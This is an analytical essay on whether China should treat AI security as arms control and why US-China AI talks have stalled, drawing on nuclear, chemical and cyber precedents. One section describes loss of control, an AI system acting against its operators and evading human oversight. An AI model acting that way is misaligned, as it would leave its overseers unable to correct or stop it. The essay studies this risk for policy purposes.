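# Whether China should treat AI security as arms control, and what stands in the way of US-China talks on AI risk

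## What treating AI security as arms control would mean

Arms control means that governments agree to limit weapons or military conduct, with or without a means of checking that the other side complies. Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons each have a treaty of this kind, and states have endorsed looser norms for conduct in cyberspace. Since 2023, a number of scholars and former officials have argued that the gravest dangers of artificial intelligence should also be subject to arms control. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and the political scientist Graham Allison made an early and prominent case for this in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), which called on Washington and Beijing to act together. The narrower question is whether China should give these dangers the same standing as nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber arms control, and why its talks with the United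 States about them have been slow and lacked substance.

There are practical reasons to put this to China in particular. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026), who was US national security adviser until January 2025, calls the two countries the world's only AI superpowers. Both have companies that build frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The Chinese models trail the best American ones by about six and a half months across dozens of tests, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. A common American argument against slowing down is that China would not wait.

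China already treats AI partly as an arms control issue. AI is a formal portfolio of the Foreign Ministry's Department of Arms Control, alongside nuclear weapons and missiles, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). The government's arms control white paper of November 2025, published on the Foreign Ministry's website, covers AI in a chapter on emerging fields, along with outer space and cyberspace. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Chinese White Paper on Arms Control in the New Era* describes that chapter as a qualitative leap. But the section on AI is titled "Military Applications of AI", and its promises concern weapons and armed forces, so it does not cover commercial models that might help terrorists or escape their developers' control.

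Washington has no equivalent office. The National Security Council, the State Department and the Pentagon share the work, so the United States also has to meet any standard set for China.

### One Chinese word for safety and security

AI security here means protection against grave harm from AI, whether through misuse, theft, malfunction or loss of control. English speakers often split this into AI safety and AI security, while Chinese speakers mostly use one word, *anquan*, for both.

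In *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), Zhao (2026) explains what is lost when Chinese uses *anquan* for both safety and security. In classical engineering usage, safety concerns harm that a system may do to its surroundings, and security concerns harm that something in the surroundings may do to the system. A cyberattack that disables a train's brakes starts as a security problem and ends as a safety problem, and an engineer with only one word for both may check the brakes and forget the attacker. Zhao, who works at Wuhan University, wants Chinese scientists to write *anbao* for security and to leave existing laws and standards as they are. For now, translators have to choose between the two English words. In the English edition of the Chinese *AI security standardization white paper* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the translator notes that either word is possible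 and chooses "security".

English usage is not much more consistent. According to *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025), technical and policy communities frequently use "safety" and "security" interchangeably, and "safety" in the International AI Safety Report includes malicious use. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* replaces "AI" with "SI", for superintelligence, as President Trump does.

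A larger difficulty is what *anquan* protects. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examines standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China released in March 2025. The standards list 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, at the top. Ten of the 17 companies that had signed a Chinese AI safety pledge three months earlier helped write the standards. China Media Project concludes that Western researchers who take the word as a sign of agreement are partly imagining that agreement.

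That evidence concerns what a chatbot may tell the public, though, not how Chinese officials think about catastrophe. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 government and company documents in the original languages and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. The documents were gathered in April 2024, before Trump revoked the executive order that supplied much of the American material, so the American half is dated. *Anquan* is probably broader than either "safety" or "security" and includes both catastrophic risk and the political security of the Party. A joint text that promised "AI *anquan*" would commit neither side to much until they had listed the harms they meant.

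The Brookings Institution in Washington and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing have started on such a list through an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security, which they have run since 2019. Diplomats call talks between scholars, former officials or companies Track II, and talks between governments Track I. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains that the two teams found they needed parallel glossaries to understand each other. At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, they put forward 20 terms for risks and exchanged definitions of nine, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

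### Four dangers

The harms that fall under AI security have four different sources, and an agreement that deals with one may do nothing about the others.

The two governments agree most easily on the danger of misuse by non-state actors, because neither has to give up a weapon of its own to oppose it. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* lists automated phishing, target selection and expert-level help with biological or chemical weapons, including where to find materials and how to proceed in the laboratory. At the Beijing summit of May 2026, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep the most powerful models from "non-state bad actors", according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. The nearest precedent is control of supplies. The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* (2023) contains a proposal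 to extend the Australia Group to language models. The group's members, which do not include China, align their export rules for the ingredients of chemical and biological weapons.

An agreement to prevent attacks by states would have to restrain each side's own forces, because either side could be the attacker. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote in September 2026 that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposes that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. AsiaOne reports that neither government has publicly endorsed these ideas.

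A military crisis can also start without anyone wanting one. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, warn that governments may find it harder to tell a technical malfunction from unintended escalation or deliberate attack. There is at least one reported near miss. According to Al Bayan's *خطأ خوارزمي قد يشعل حرباً* ("An algorithmic error could ignite a war"), an intelligence report prepared with AI wrongly claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme, and US forces got ready to intercept it before senior officials found the mistake. The account is second-hand, as the newspaper took it from an analysis in an American magazine. Brookings finds no widely accepted method of estimating how likely such crises are. The usual remedy is a confidence-building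 measure, such as a hotline or advance notification, which lowers the risk of misreading without changing either side's arsenal.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. This could begin without an enemy's involvement, in a company's own data centre in either country. In September 2026 TC260, China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI, wrote that whether AI's development may outrun human control "demands attention and vigilance". The translation comes from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* by MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against the unchecked development of advanced AI. To limit this danger, a government would have to restrict what its own companies train, which would directly affect its contest with the other country for the lead in AI.

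The term "loss of control" can also mislead. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) reports that Chinese literature had no established definition of the term for AI, and defines it as a system failing to operate in line with human objectives, or humans being unable to effectively oversee it and intervene. The glossary also includes the escape of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons to extremists under the same heading. A Chinese and an American negotiator could therefore both promise to prevent loss of control, with one meaning that extremists should not get weapons knowledge and the other that AI systems should stay under human control.

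### What four existing regimes require

The arrangements people cite as models for AI differ most in verification, which is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement.

| Regime | What states promise | Who checks | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT, 1970) | Five nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament; all other members forgo the bomb | Inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) audit nuclear material in the states without weapons | No inspection of the five arsenals |
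| Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | Members never make, hold or use chemical weapons, and destroy any they have | Inspectors visit military and industrial sites that members declare | Hidden sites, unless a member demands a special inspection |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1975) | Members never develop, make or stockpile biological weapons | Nobody; members file voluntary annual reports | No inspectorate |
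| UN cyber norms (2015) | Voluntary restraint, for example towards critical infrastructure in peacetime | Nobody; victims make their own accusations | No treaty and no binding force |

Under nuclear safeguards, inspectors weigh and seal material, compare it with the operator's records and look for anything missing. The IAEA's unit of concern is as small as eight kilograms of plutonium. Chemical inspectors check whether a plant makes what its owner declared. Biological work is harder to verify because the equipment that grows a vaccine strain can also grow a pathogen. The biological treaty has had no inspectors for half a century, although the Chinese government's white paper calls for a binding protocol to add them.

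"The same seriousness" could therefore mean foreign inspections of companies, a ban that everyone takes on trust, or voluntary norms like those that govern cyberspace. A Chinese official who promised to treat AI as China treats cyber would be promising very little. The older regimes are also changing. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) records that the 2026 NPT review conference ended without an agreed document and that the nuclear powers are putting their effort into deterrence. Perry World House nevertheless sees more room for agreements on the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons than on other nuclear or AI matters.

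How strong a common American objection is also depends on the model of arms control chosen. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that Beijing favours arms control for AI because it intends to cheat. In their view, American courts and agencies would enforce a treaty at home, while the Communist Party would make sure its own people ignored the rules. Whether or not they are right about Beijing's intentions, the asymmetry they describe is a serious problem for any regime that relies on each state to police itself. It matters much less if inspectors can check compliance on site. The objection is therefore about verification, which is the hardest part of arms control to apply to AI.

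### How AI differs from a warhead

Sullivan thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons has some merit but fails in several ways. Missiles and warheads have detectable signatures and can be counted, but nobody can count algorithms that way, let alone discover everything a given algorithm can do. A model is a file, so a thief can copy it and leave the original in place. 80,000 Hours notes that most of the leading Chinese companies release their best models as open-weight, which means they publish the trained parameters. Anyone can then run and alter the models, and no government can recall the copies. A developer can also train a new model on the outputs of a rival's, a technique called distillation, and acquire some of its abilities without access to the file. Compute, the processing power that trains and runs the models, can still be counted because it comes from specialised chips in large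 buildings.

AI is also general-purpose. Sullivan contrasts it with nuclear technology, where he sees a fairly straightforward line between peaceful power and weapons. That line seems less clear than he suggests, since the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. Chemical inspectors have dealt with dual use from the start, and most of their inspections in China have been at civilian factories. Dual use is a harder problem with AI because a chemical plant makes particular substances, whereas a single model may design a drug and then a toxin with no change to the equipment.

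Private companies developed more than 90 per cent of the leading AI models of 2025, according to the analysis that Al Bayan summarises, so a government may not know what it is promising to limit. Negotiators on nuclear arms knew roughly what a bomb would do, but Sullivan says experts disagree about how far and how fast AI will advance, with predictions ranging from a slow spread over decades to superintelligence within a few years.

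### Five tests of seriousness

Since no single regime sets the standard, it makes sense to ask the same five questions of every agreement, and of both governments.

1. Does it have standing at leader level? The strongest form is a written text in the leaders' own names, with orders to officials to carry it out. In November 2026 Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA found nothing about it in any written statement from the talks. That is attention from the top in a weak form.

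2. Is there a permanent negotiating body? This means officials with a mandate and a calendar, who meet even when no summit is coming. An office at home is not enough if it has no regular counterpart across the table.

3. Are the commitments specific? Both sides should be able to recognise a breach. Jiang asks for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" because, without one, each country could use the same words to justify a different degree of autonomy for its machines.

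4. Can anyone verify it? Inspection is the most demanding kind of check. An agreement with no limits in it, such as one to set up a hotline, needs less, though each side can still find out whether the other picks up.

5. Does it survive a political quarrel? In February 2023 Chinese officials declined to answer American calls about the balloon that had drifted over the United States, as AsiaOne recalls, although a line for military crises existed. Strict terms are no guarantee either. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, had numerical ceilings and provided for inspections, and it expired in February 2026 with no successor. Perry World House names Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about China's nuclear build-up as key reasons.

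## China's record in nuclear, biological and chemical arms control

China came late to most of the treaties that people now offer as models for AI. It tested its first atomic bomb in 1964 but did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. Judged by membership alone, it has since caught up with the United States. Both countries have signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but neither has ratified it.

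| Treaty | China | United States | Inspection inside China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Joined 1984 | Joined 1975 | None |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Joined 1992 | Joined 1970 | Only at civilian sites that China volunteers |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Signed 1996, never ratified | Signed 1996, never ratified | Monitoring stations, but no inspections until the treaty takes effect |
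| Chemical Weapons Convention | Founding member, 1997 | Founding member, 1997 | Regular visits to declared sites |

The test-ban treaty takes effect only when 44 named states, including China and the United States, have ratified it. China has not ratified it, but the State Council Information Office's November 2025 white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), lists it among the treaties China has joined. The white paper supports the treaty's early entry into force but gives no date for ratification. China is helping to prepare for the treaty by hosting monitoring stations, the newest of them certified at Kunming in August 2025, and says it has kept to a moratorium on tests. In October 2025, Trump ordered the United States to resume testing, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Winter 2026 Bulletin* (2026) records. A Chinese spokesperson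 called on Washington to respect the treaty and the US moratorium, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper*.

China's record looks best on chemical weapons. International inspectors had visited Chinese sites 701 times by the end of 2024, including 508 visits to civilian factories, according to the government's white paper. The government also says that no other member has declared more industrial facilities or received more inspections. The number of inspections partly reflects the size of China's chemical industry. Still, foreign officials routinely check commercial plants in China, and the government presents this as an achievement.

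China wants stricter biological arms control than the United States does. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol of the kind China still wants, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose company secrets. China also gives up little by supporting such a protocol as long as it can rely on the United States to block it.

### No first use and no limits

China promises never to use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances. None of the other four nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty makes that promise. In January 1994 China sent the other four a draft treaty on mutual no-first-use, and it repeated the proposal in a working paper in July 2024. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) notes that critics call the idea unenforceable and possibly counterproductive. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot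 verify whether a leader would keep a no-first-use promise once a war began.

Beijing is much less willing to accept limits on warhead numbers. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated that China had 620 warheads in January 2026, compared with 5,042 for the United States and 5,420 for Russia, according to AMAC's *Trump, Xi, Putin Hold First Nuclear Summit Amid Global Tensions* (2026). The American and Russian totals include retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. Without those, the totals are about 3,700 and 4,400, according to a Council on Foreign Relations count cited in Portal Obronny's *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START* (2026) ("Arms control after New START").

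China's nuclear arsenal is growing, though the pace is uncertain. SIPRI estimated that China had 500 warheads at the start of 2024 and about 600 a year later, according to Mail.ru's *SCMP* (2025), a Russian digest of a South China Morning Post article. Growth in the latest year would then be much slower, though estimates of a secret force may be too imprecise to support that comparison. *Donald Trump's Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China's Hands* (Feng, 2026) reports that the Pentagon expects China to pass 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade, which would require adding roughly 75 to 95 a year.

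Beijing cites this disparity as its reason for refusing three-way limits. A freeze at today's totals would hold China at about an eighth of the American number. In the white paper, the government says the countries with the largest arsenals have "special and primary responsibilities" and should make deep, verifiable and legally binding cuts. The other nuclear powers would join "when conditions are ripe", but the government does not define those conditions.

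Portal Obronny, a Polish defence site, regards secrecy as the more serious obstacle. A country that will not use nuclear weapons first needs forces that can survive an attack, and a country with a small arsenal protects it by hiding it. Any verified treaty requires data on what weapons exist and where they are, which would help an enemy choose targets. On this reading, a better offer from Washington would not change Beijing's mind, because the resistance follows from its doctrine. The white paper is consistent with this view, since it defines transparency in terms of intentions and policies and gives no warhead count. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, thinks more detail was never likely.

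These reasons carry less weight as China's arsenal grows. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump and Xi Take a First Step Toward Better Relations* attributes much of the growth to Chinese worries about American missile defence and conventional forces, and argues that China has one less reason to avoid talks on nuclear risk if it is more confident of surviving a first strike. Some limits would also barely constrain Beijing. New START allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar cited by the European Council on Foreign Relations, thinks China would probably stay under that ceiling even if it loaded every launcher it has. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also obliges China, like the other nuclear powers, to pursue negotiations on ending the arms race. China has good reason to reject equal cuts while it has fewer warheads, but that is a poor argument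 for refusing to discuss limits.

### The nuclear talks of 2023 and 2024

American and Chinese officials met in Washington in November 2023 for their first arms control talks in five years, which China called "consultations". According to the European Council on Foreign Relations, the Americans asked for more openness about China's nuclear forces and for steps to reduce strategic risks, and the meeting reportedly achieved little. China suspended the talks in July 2024, citing American arms sales to Taiwan.

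Beijing suspended the talks in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan, a dispute unrelated to nuclear weapons. It treats arms control talks as part of the whole relationship, so a quarrel elsewhere can end them. American officials would prefer to protect the talks from such quarrels, as Washington and Moscow managed to do for much of the Cold War. Feng argues that Beijing uses the promise of dialogue, and the threat to walk out, to extract changes in American policy. The 2024 suspension fits that account, although it did not stop the arms sales. It also fits a simpler explanation, that Beijing wanted to punish Washington over Taiwan and had little to lose by suspending talks that were making no progress.

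Contacts resumed in 2026 on a smaller scale. An American official said that Washington had given China and Russia detailed proposals on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. American and Chinese officials met at least three times that year on the margins of meetings of the five recognised nuclear powers, and the Americans asked for more notice of missile tests. The count of meetings comes from *Arms Control Today*, as cited by the conservative newsletter Amuse on X in *China Will Soon Have 1,000 Nuclear Missiles* (2026). In its report to the NPT review conference in April, which the newsletter also quotes, China again rejected three-way disarmament talks at this stage.

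In May Trump said he had raised a three-way cap on warheads with Xi and received "a very positive response", according to the Associated Press' *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026). No Chinese commitment followed. The Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* recounts that Putin had offered to keep to New START's central ceilings for another year and that Trump did not take up the offer. Trump said he wanted a broader format that would include China. The only numerical limits in force lapsed while Washington pursued a deal that Beijing had consistently refused.

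### The declaration at Shenzhen

Trump, Xi and Putin held their first three-way meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The four points of their "Declaration toward Peace" cover nuclear weapons, fuel supplies, UN reform and the immunity of state officials, according to Anews' *China, Russia, US say nuclear war cannot be won* (2026). The leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

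They set no date for it and did not mention negotiations on cutting arsenals. Putin acknowledged afterwards that the text was not ambitious and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, cited by Portal Obronny, says nuclear matters took up eighty minutes, mostly at the Americans' initiative. He points out that the five recognised nuclear powers used the same sentence about nuclear war in January 2022, and that their dialogue has run since 2010 without measurable results in arms control. Bessent spoke of "very robust discussion" on containing the growth of nuclear weapons, according to Anews, but the declaration includes none of it. Judging by the full text in Newsbomb's *«Ένας πυρηνικός πόλεμος δεν πρέπει να διεξαχθεί»* (2026) ("A nuclear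 war must not be fought"), the declaration does not mention AI either.

China agreed to discuss nuclear risk with just the United States and Russia, after long refusing three-way arms control talks. Lebanon24's *تعهّد نووي يجمع ترامب وشي وبوتين* (2026) ("A nuclear pledge unites Trump, Xi and Putin") summarizes an analysis in the American magazine Responsible Statecraft that describes this as significant. Xi also proposed regular high-level exchanges and a mechanism for crisis communication, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, but the declaration does not set up that mechanism.

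The day before the meeting, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) set a modest standard for success, which was that the leaders commit to a dialogue and give clear directives to start it. The leaders made the commitment, but on directives, Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi said only that the three countries would continue to coordinate at working level. The Shenzhen summit therefore made nuclear risk a matter for the leaders, but whether it also leads to a negotiating body depends on meetings that nobody has yet scheduled.

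### Arms control as a struggle

Many American officials believe that Beijing never wanted such talks to succeed. McGuire makes this case in detail in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He worked on US-Russia arms control at the State Department in the first Trump administration and led AI policy towards China at Biden's National Security Council. He writes that leading strategists of the People's Liberation Army describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. He expects Beijing to see any agreement that limits its AI capabilities the same way.

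McGuire does not name the strategists or their books, so his essay alone does not show how widely the army shares their view or how much it influences diplomats. But the government's own statements are consistent with that view. In the white paper, it accuses "a certain country", plainly the United States, of seeking absolute strategic superiority, and complains that a handful of countries restrict the peaceful use of technology in the name of non-proliferation. Artyom Lukin, a Russian scholar quoted in the article that Mail.ru summarises, says Beijing considers three-way nuclear talks an American strategy for containing China's rise.

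In the same article, Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, portrays Beijing as more opportunistic. He said in September 2025 that if New START expired, China could accuse Washington and Moscow of undermining arms control. In May 2026 Xi and Putin issued a joint statement that criticised Washington for letting the treaty lapse and called its planned missile defence system a threat to strategic stability, according to Gulf Today's *Xi and Putin condemn America's irresponsible N-policy at summit* (2026). The statement did not criticise Moscow, which had offered to keep the treaty's limits.

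China is not alone in seeing arms control as a contest. McGuire advises Washington to apply "maximum pressure", widen its lead in AI and negotiate seriously once China has little leverage. A Chinese strategist who believes that strong powers use arms control to protect their advantages could cite that advice as proof. Agreement is still possible, since the Soviet Union and the United States signed treaties even though both bargained for advantage. But seeing arms control as a contest suggests that China will judge a proposed limit first by its effect on the gap between China and the United States, and then by the danger it would reduce.

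### Does China keep its word?

McGuire also writes that China has a poor record of keeping its arms control commitments. He gives no examples, but there are some to consider.

China's best-documented breach came in the mid-1990s, after it had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, when a state-owned company sold Pakistan ring magnets for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. China had also helped Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s, before it joined the treaty. Under American pressure, it promised in 1996 not to help nuclear facilities closed to international inspectors. It has since built a system of export control laws, most recently adding regulations on dual-use goods in December 2024.

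A newer accusation is harder to assess. The Arms Control Association reports that American officials allege China carried out a secret nuclear test explosion in 2020. China says it has always honoured its testing moratorium. On-site inspections under the test-ban treaty could examine the charge, but they cannot begin until the treaty takes effect, which the United States and China are both holding up. American doubts about Chinese military biology are equally hard to settle without inspectors.

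McGuire's description of China's record as "poor" seems too strong for the chemical treaty, where outsiders have had the most access, and unproven for the treaties without inspections. The Pakistani case supports him, but it is old. The lack of proof offers little reassurance, though, because without inspections outsiders cannot distinguish compliance from a well-hidden breach.

Beijing usually replies by pointing to American conduct. In the white paper, the government recalls that the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Both treaties allowed withdrawal, so neither exit was a breach, and Washington justified the second by accusing Russia of cheating. Still, a government deciding whether to accept limits on AI would want to know how long the United States would stay in the agreement. Washington has also missed deadlines,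 destroying its last declared chemical weapons in 2023, eleven years after the Chemical Weapons Convention required it to.

### The missing Cuban crisis

McGuire's second explanation for Chinese scepticism is that China's leaders never went through anything like the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and so lack the visceral sense of responsibility it left in Washington and Moscow. He writes that nuclear talks between the two governments produced nothing substantive until the crisis frightened both sides. Within about nine months, they had signed the Hotline Agreement and the Limited Test Ban Treaty.

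The timing of the two 1963 agreements supports him, but the rule has at least one exception. Both superpowers signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, three years before the crisis. It bans nuclear explosions on the continent and lets members inspect one another's bases.

China has been through nuclear crises, but never with a country of equal strength. American leaders threatened it with nuclear weapons in the 1950s, during the Korean War and the confrontations over the Taiwan Strait. In 1969, after clashes on the Soviet border, the Chinese leadership feared a Soviet nuclear strike and left Beijing. In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev could each destroy much of the other's country, and both came away wanting ways to step back from a confrontation. China was much weaker than its opponent each time, and its leaders concluded that they needed a bomb that could survive an attack.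 The white paper still gives "nuclear threats and blackmail" as the reason China built one.

McGuire lists waiting for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis as one of Washington's options, but rejects it as a gamble on disaster. It may be an even worse gamble than he says, because China's history suggests that its leaders would build AI faster if such a scare convinced them that American AI had put them at America's mercy.

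### AI beside space and cyberspace

In the white paper's chapter on emerging fields, the government asks for the most on outer space, less on cyberspace and the least on military AI. It wants a legally binding treaty on space, and in 2008 it submitted a draft with Russia that would ban weapons in orbit and the use of force against satellites. American officials have long objected that the draft has no means of verification and omits ground-launched anti-satellite weapons, a type China tested in 2007. On cyberspace, the government promises to fully observe the UN's voluntary framework, stresses each state's sovereignty over its own networks, and supports new legal instruments only when conditions permit.

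There is no draft treaty, numerical limit or system of checks for AI. The Chinese government wants weapons to remain under human control, a principle that China and the United States have also addressed in their own statements, and calls for a governance framework based on broad consensus. It promises quality control, plans for responding to risks, and steps against proliferation. It declares that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race". This closely resembles its promise never to enter a nuclear arms race, which it has kept repeating while its nuclear arsenal grows.

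### If China treated AI like the bomb

If China applied its nuclear policy to AI unchanged, its leaders would make a solemn pledge about use, such as never letting a machine launch an attack on its own, and would probably repeat it for decades. They would expect the United States to accept limits first, because American companies have better models and far more compute. They would explain their intentions but keep quiet about their training runs and data centres. They would sometimes volunteer a warning before taking a dangerous step, as China did in September 2024 before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific. The talks could stop at any time over an arms sale to Taiwan.

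That would help somewhat in a military crisis. It would do little to prevent loss of control, because a limit on AI training that kept China behind the leader is the kind its nuclear diplomats have refused for decades. Americans who ask Beijing to treat AI as seriously as nuclear weapons may not realise that it could do so and still refuse such a limit.

Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) proposes a first step that would require no limits. One government would share its assessment of the risks of particular military systems, especially those that use AI, and the other would comment on it or correct it. Beijing dislikes this kind of openness about capabilities, but each side would choose which systems to discuss.

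The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better standard to hold China to. Beijing let foreign inspectors into hundreds of civilian factories under rules that apply equally to every member, and it had no chemical arsenal that it wanted to keep or enlarge. It resists rules that would lock in an inferior position, as a cap on AI capabilities would while Chinese models trail American ones. A common duty to stop models from helping terrorists make a pathogen would not put China at that disadvantage. Under such a duty, Washington could reasonably ask China for the kind of access it already gives chemical inspectors, provided that American laboratories gave inspectors the same access.

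## The 2015 US-China agreement on cyber theft

The United States and China have already made one notable promise about software. In September 2015, during Xi's state visit to Washington, he and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets to benefit its own firms. Much of the public evidence on whether they kept that promise came from private companies, as it probably would for a promise about AI.

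According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015), the two governments agreed that neither would "conduct or knowingly support" online theft of intellectual property "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". They also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime, to hold high-level talks twice a year, and to set up a hotline for problems with those requests. They did not sign a treaty, and Conventus Law (2015), a legal publication, noted three weeks later that they had not released a more detailed text.

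Under these terms, a government answered only for hacking that it carried out or knowingly supported. Xi told Obama that he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people, and Obama said he understood, according to the transcript of *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (The American Presidency Project, 2015). The pledge also covered only theft meant to help companies. China could steal the design of a jet engine for its air force without breaking the pledge, but not to help a company build airliners. Xi left out this condition when he described the pledge to reporters, at least in the interpreter's version. *Xi, Obama take aim at cybertheft* (Wu and Zhang, 2015), in the state newspaper China Daily, also left it out, reporting an agreement "not to conduct or support cybertheft".

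The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage. A few months earlier, American officials had discovered that hackers they believed to be Chinese had taken the records of about 22 million people from the US government's personnel office. The agreement would not have forbidden that. It also did not stop either side from breaking into the other's power grid in peacetime and preparing to disable it in a war.

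Washington had its own reasons to limit the agreement to commercial theft. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency contractor, had shown the agency spying on the Chinese company Huawei and on Brazil's state oil company. American officials answered that they did not pass such findings to American firms, and Obama repeated in 2015 that the United States did not spy for commercial gain. By its own account, then, the United States gave up nothing in the agreement. China also said that it opposed the theft of commercial secrets, so each government promised not to do something it denied doing.

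### Indictments and a threat of sanctions

Obama had raised cyber theft with Xi since their first summit in 2013 but had made little progress. In May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five officers of the People's Liberation Army for hacking American companies, the first such charges against employees of a foreign government. China suspended a joint working group on cyber issues in response, much as it suspended nuclear talks ten years later.

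In April 2015 Obama gave himself the power to freeze the assets of foreign hackers and of those who profited from the hacking. By late summer newspapers were reporting that his administration was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies. On 16 September he called the cyber thefts "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. Xi had already sent his security chief, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington to negotiate.

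Obama kept the threat of sanctions after the pledge. At the press conference, he said the question was whether words would be "followed by actions" and that he could still impose sanctions for past or future thefts. This gave China a reason to comply that did not depend on inspectors or goodwill, but compliance might last only as long as Beijing took the threat seriously.

### What FireEye counted

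The best public evidence on compliance comes from FireEye, an American security company that investigated break-ins for its clients. For *Redline Drawn* (2016), FireEye reviewed activity since early 2013 by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. It found 262 cases in which a group had remotely entered a victim's network, 182 of them at organisations in the United States and 80 in 25 other countries.

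FireEye recorded more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). But McClatchy (2018) reported that the monthly count had already fallen below 30 in the months before Obama and Xi made the agreement. Well over half of the decline therefore came before it.

The intrusions also continued. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. In spring 2016, three of them broke into the networks of four companies connected with semiconductor manufacturing, though FireEye saw no data theft there. Another group gathered files on navigation software at an American technology company and appeared to be preparing to steal them. FireEye could not tell whether such a theft would serve the Chinese armed forces or a Chinese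 business, because navigation technology is useful to both. The 2015 pledge forbade only theft that would benefit businesses, so even a well-documented theft might not prove a breach.

These numbers are incomplete because FireEye saw mainly its own customers' networks and could not count undetected intrusions. But it had no commercial reason to report a decline. Its business depended partly on large break-ins, and it cut jobs and lowered its 2016 revenue forecast from at least $780 million to at most $728 million, according to IBTimes UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs*.

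Although a second round of talks had gone well, an American official told Reuters that the government was not ready to declare that China was fully complying, according to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*. Security executives and government advisers were more positive in Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), saying that China appeared to be keeping its word.

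### Why the intrusions fell

Even if China was keeping the pledge, it may have been doing so for other reasons. The Diplomat's *Are Chinese Cyberattacks Against US Targets in Decline* (2016) interpreted FireEye's data as showing that the agreement had only a small effect. In *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds*, Sanger (2016) wrote that American intelligence officials largely agreed with FireEye's explanation, which gave more weight to American pressure and changes inside China than to the agreement.

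American pressure seems to explain the timing of the decline best, since it began in mid-2014, within weeks of the indictments. The five officers were unlikely ever to appear in an American court, but the charges showed that Washington could identify individual hackers and was willing to embarrass Beijing by naming them. FireEye also recorded a further drop shortly before Xi's visit, and the Chinese authorities may have arranged that drop to avoid bad publicity.

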